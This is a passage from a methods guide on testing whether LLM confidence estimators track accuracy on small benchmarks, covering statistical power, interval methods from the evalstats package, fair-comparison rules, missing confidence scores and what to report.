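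Choosing an estimator on half of 30 questions and testing it on the other half usually gives less power than testing every estimator on all 30 with a Bonferroni correction. If the true correlation is 0.5, the test on 15 held-out questions has 47% power, even if the first 15 led to the right choice. The corrected test on all 30 has 60% power for five estimators and about 50% for ten. It is better to choose the estimator on an earlier year's contest and keep the new contest for the test. The model may have seen the old problems in training, which could make the choice worse but wouldn't invalidate the final test.

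### What evalstats covers

Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, introduces evalstats, a free Python package that chooses statistical methods for small evaluations. Arawjo simulated pass/fail scores, scores between 0 and 1, and ratings from 1 to 5, and also drew small samples from real benchmark results. These are the recommendations for 15 to 100 questions:

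| Quantity | Recommended method |
|---|---|
| One model's pass rate | Wilson interval |
| One model's average score | t interval on a log-odds scale |
| Difference between two pass rates on the same questions | Bonett–Price interval |
| Difference between two average scores on the same questions | t interval on a log-odds scale, or a Bayesian interval for 1-to-5 ratings |
| Several intervals at once | Šidák correction, slightly less strict than Bonferroni |
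| Several p-values | Shaffer's procedure below 30 questions, Romano–Wolf from 30 |

Arawjo strongly advises against using bootstrap intervals with fewer than 100 questions. In simulations with 30 questions, which included deliberately lopsided cases, the ordinary bootstrap interval for the difference between pass rates contained the true value 76% of the time, compared with 98% for the Bonett–Price interval. On real benchmark results, the bootstrap interval contained the true value 91% of the time.

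The choice of correction mattered much less. With scores between 0 and 1, the chance of showing that the best condition beat every other one ranged from 39% with Bonferroni to just under 42% with Shaffer's procedure or Romano–Wolf.

The paper does not cover tests or intervals for correlations. It uses Pearson's and Spearman's coefficients only to measure how well a language model's marks agree with human ones. Its recommended intervals therefore can't be used for a correlation between confidence and accuracy, and its bootstrap results are only indirect evidence. Those results are still a reason for caution, because the bootstrap test for a correlation also gave too many false positives in DiCiccio and Romano's small samples.

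Holm's and Shaffer's procedures can be used here because they require only valid p-values. Shaffer's also uses the logic of pairwise comparisons. With three estimators, once A and B are known to differ, C can equal at most one of them, so the two remaining tests can each be run at the full 0.05 level. Evalstats reports no statistics for fewer than 15 questions, so it can't be used on a set of ten.

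### Rules for a fair comparison

Four rules concern how researchers run the estimators:

- All estimators score the same answers to the same questions. Otherwise, one may win because its answers happened to be easier to judge. In *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency* (2026), the researchers generated up to 128 answers per problem once and used that pool for every method.
- Researchers choose prompts, thresholds and other settings on different questions. Otherwise, the estimator with the most settings to adjust has an advantage. Arawjo applies the same rule to language models used as judges, and counts even an informal look at the errors followed by a change of prompt as cheating.
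- Every estimator gets the same number of answers and tokens, or the paper states what each one used. Otherwise, a costly method may look like a clever one. Merdjanovska and colleagues found almost equal areas for averaging four stated confidences (0.734) and for weighting the digits of a single one by their token probabilities (0.736). The first cost 6.8 times as much as a plain answer and the second 1.7 times.
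- Researchers decide beforehand whether a high score means confidence or uncertainty. A worthless estimator then has a 2.5% chance of a significant result in its favour. If they can reverse the score afterwards, the chance is 5%. For ten independent estimators, the figures are 22% and 40%.

### Missing and undefined values

Software often fails to extract a model's stated confidence, because models don't always put the number in the expected place. *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency* covers five models and four sets of contest and olympiad problems. The software failed to extract 27% of the confidences on a scale from 0 to 100 overall, and 56% for gpt-oss-20b on AIME 2025. An estimator that used token probabilities instead failed 0.01% of the time.

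The researchers compared dropping the missing scores to replacing each with the median score for the same problem. AUROC differed by at most 0.031 and the best method never changed, but both approaches assume that the missing scores were much like the others.

That assumption can matter a lot in a small set. Suppose 24 of 30 answers have readable confidences, and that 18 of these are right and six wrong, with an AUROC of 0.80. Of the six answers with unreadable confidences, three are right and three wrong. The AUROC for all 30 answers could be anywhere from 0.46 to 0.89, depending on what those six confidences would have been.

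How unreadable responses are counted also affects calibration. *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (2026) compares models in English and 16 African languages. Counting unreadable responses as wrong answers, assigned either average or full confidence, raised the calibration error by 0.03 to 0.04 in the African languages and by 0.05 to 0.06 in English, which changed the gap between English and the African languages.

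A sound rule is to report the share of missing scores for each estimator, then compare the estimators on the questions where all of them have a score. This was necessary in Ding's comparison because stated confidence was available for only 39 of 50 questions. A second analysis can include all the questions and rank missing scores lowest, since a user would probably doubt an answer that has no confidence score.

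Comparing accuracy on questions with and without a readable confidence score also helps, as *Self-Reported Confidence of Large Language Models in Gastroenterology* (2025) does for models with many missing scores. If a model is wrong more often where its confidence is missing, the common subset leaves out many of the errors that the estimator was meant to detect. The study also excluded four models that gave no confidence on more than half of the questions. Such a cutoff is reasonable if researchers set it before seeing the results.

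The rule for undefined coefficients should depend on the cause. If accuracy is constant, no estimator can be tested, so researchers should drop that model or dataset for every estimator. If accuracy varies but confidence is constant, they should give the estimator a correlation of zero or an AUROC of 0.5, because leaving out the result would reward the estimator for failing to track accuracy.

*Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency* computes AUROC separately for each problem, using the model's answers to that problem, then averages over the problems that have both right and wrong answers. This excludes problems that the model always or never solves, which may be the majority in a 30-question contest.

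### What to report

Arawjo cites a survey of more than 400 benchmark papers, of which only 16% reported any statistics. For a correlation between confidence and accuracy, readers need the following:

| Item | What readers can check with it |
|---|---|
| Number of questions | Whether the intervals are plausible |
| Number of wrong answers | How small the p-value could have been |
| Distinct accuracy values and the largest tie | How high Spearman's coefficient could go |
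| Answers per question | How noisy the measured accuracy is |
| Scatter plot | Whether one question produces the correlation |
| Each coefficient with its interval | How strong the association could be |
| Interval for each difference, and the correlation between the estimators | Whether one estimator is better than another |
| Every estimator, label and subset tried | Whether the correction covers all the tests |
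| Confidence and accuracy for each question | All of the above, and any other measure |

Miller proposes a similar layout for comparing the accuracy of two models. Each row covers one benchmark and gives the paired difference, its standard error and confidence interval, and the correlation between the models' scores. If a language model marked the answers, readers also need its exact version and prompt.

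The last row of the table is the most useful, and reporting it for 30 questions takes less than a page. The prefix-consistency paper went further and released its whole pool of answers, so others can reproduce every reported number.

A results paragraph for a hypothetical study of 30 questions could read as follows:

> The model attempted each of 30 contest problems 16 times, and 298 of the 480 answers were right. Accuracy took 13 distinct values, with nine problems at 100% and three at 0%. The analysis plan, dated before the first run, specified Spearman's coefficient between sampled accuracy and each of two confidence estimators: agreement over 16 further answers, and confidence stated with one further answer. For both, a higher score means more confidence. The coefficient was 0.55 for agreement (95% interval 0.23 to 0.76, permutation p = 0.002, Holm-adjusted p = 0.004) and 0.35 for stated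 confidence (−0.02 to 0.64, p = 0.06, adjusted p = 0.06). The difference was 0.20 (−0.10 to 0.52, paired permutation p = 0.18), and the two estimators correlated at 0.60. The intervals for the coefficients use Fisher's transformation adjusted for ranks, and the interval for the difference uses Zou's method. Two stated confidences were unreadable, and we ranked them lowest, as the plan specified. On the other 28 problems, the coefficient was 0.53 for agreement and 0.33 for stated confidence. Agreement tracks accuracy on problems like these, though the association could be weak or strong. We cannot tell from these data whether agreement is better than stated confidence, and agreement needs 16 times as many answers. The supplement contains scatter plots, all answers and scores, and the code.
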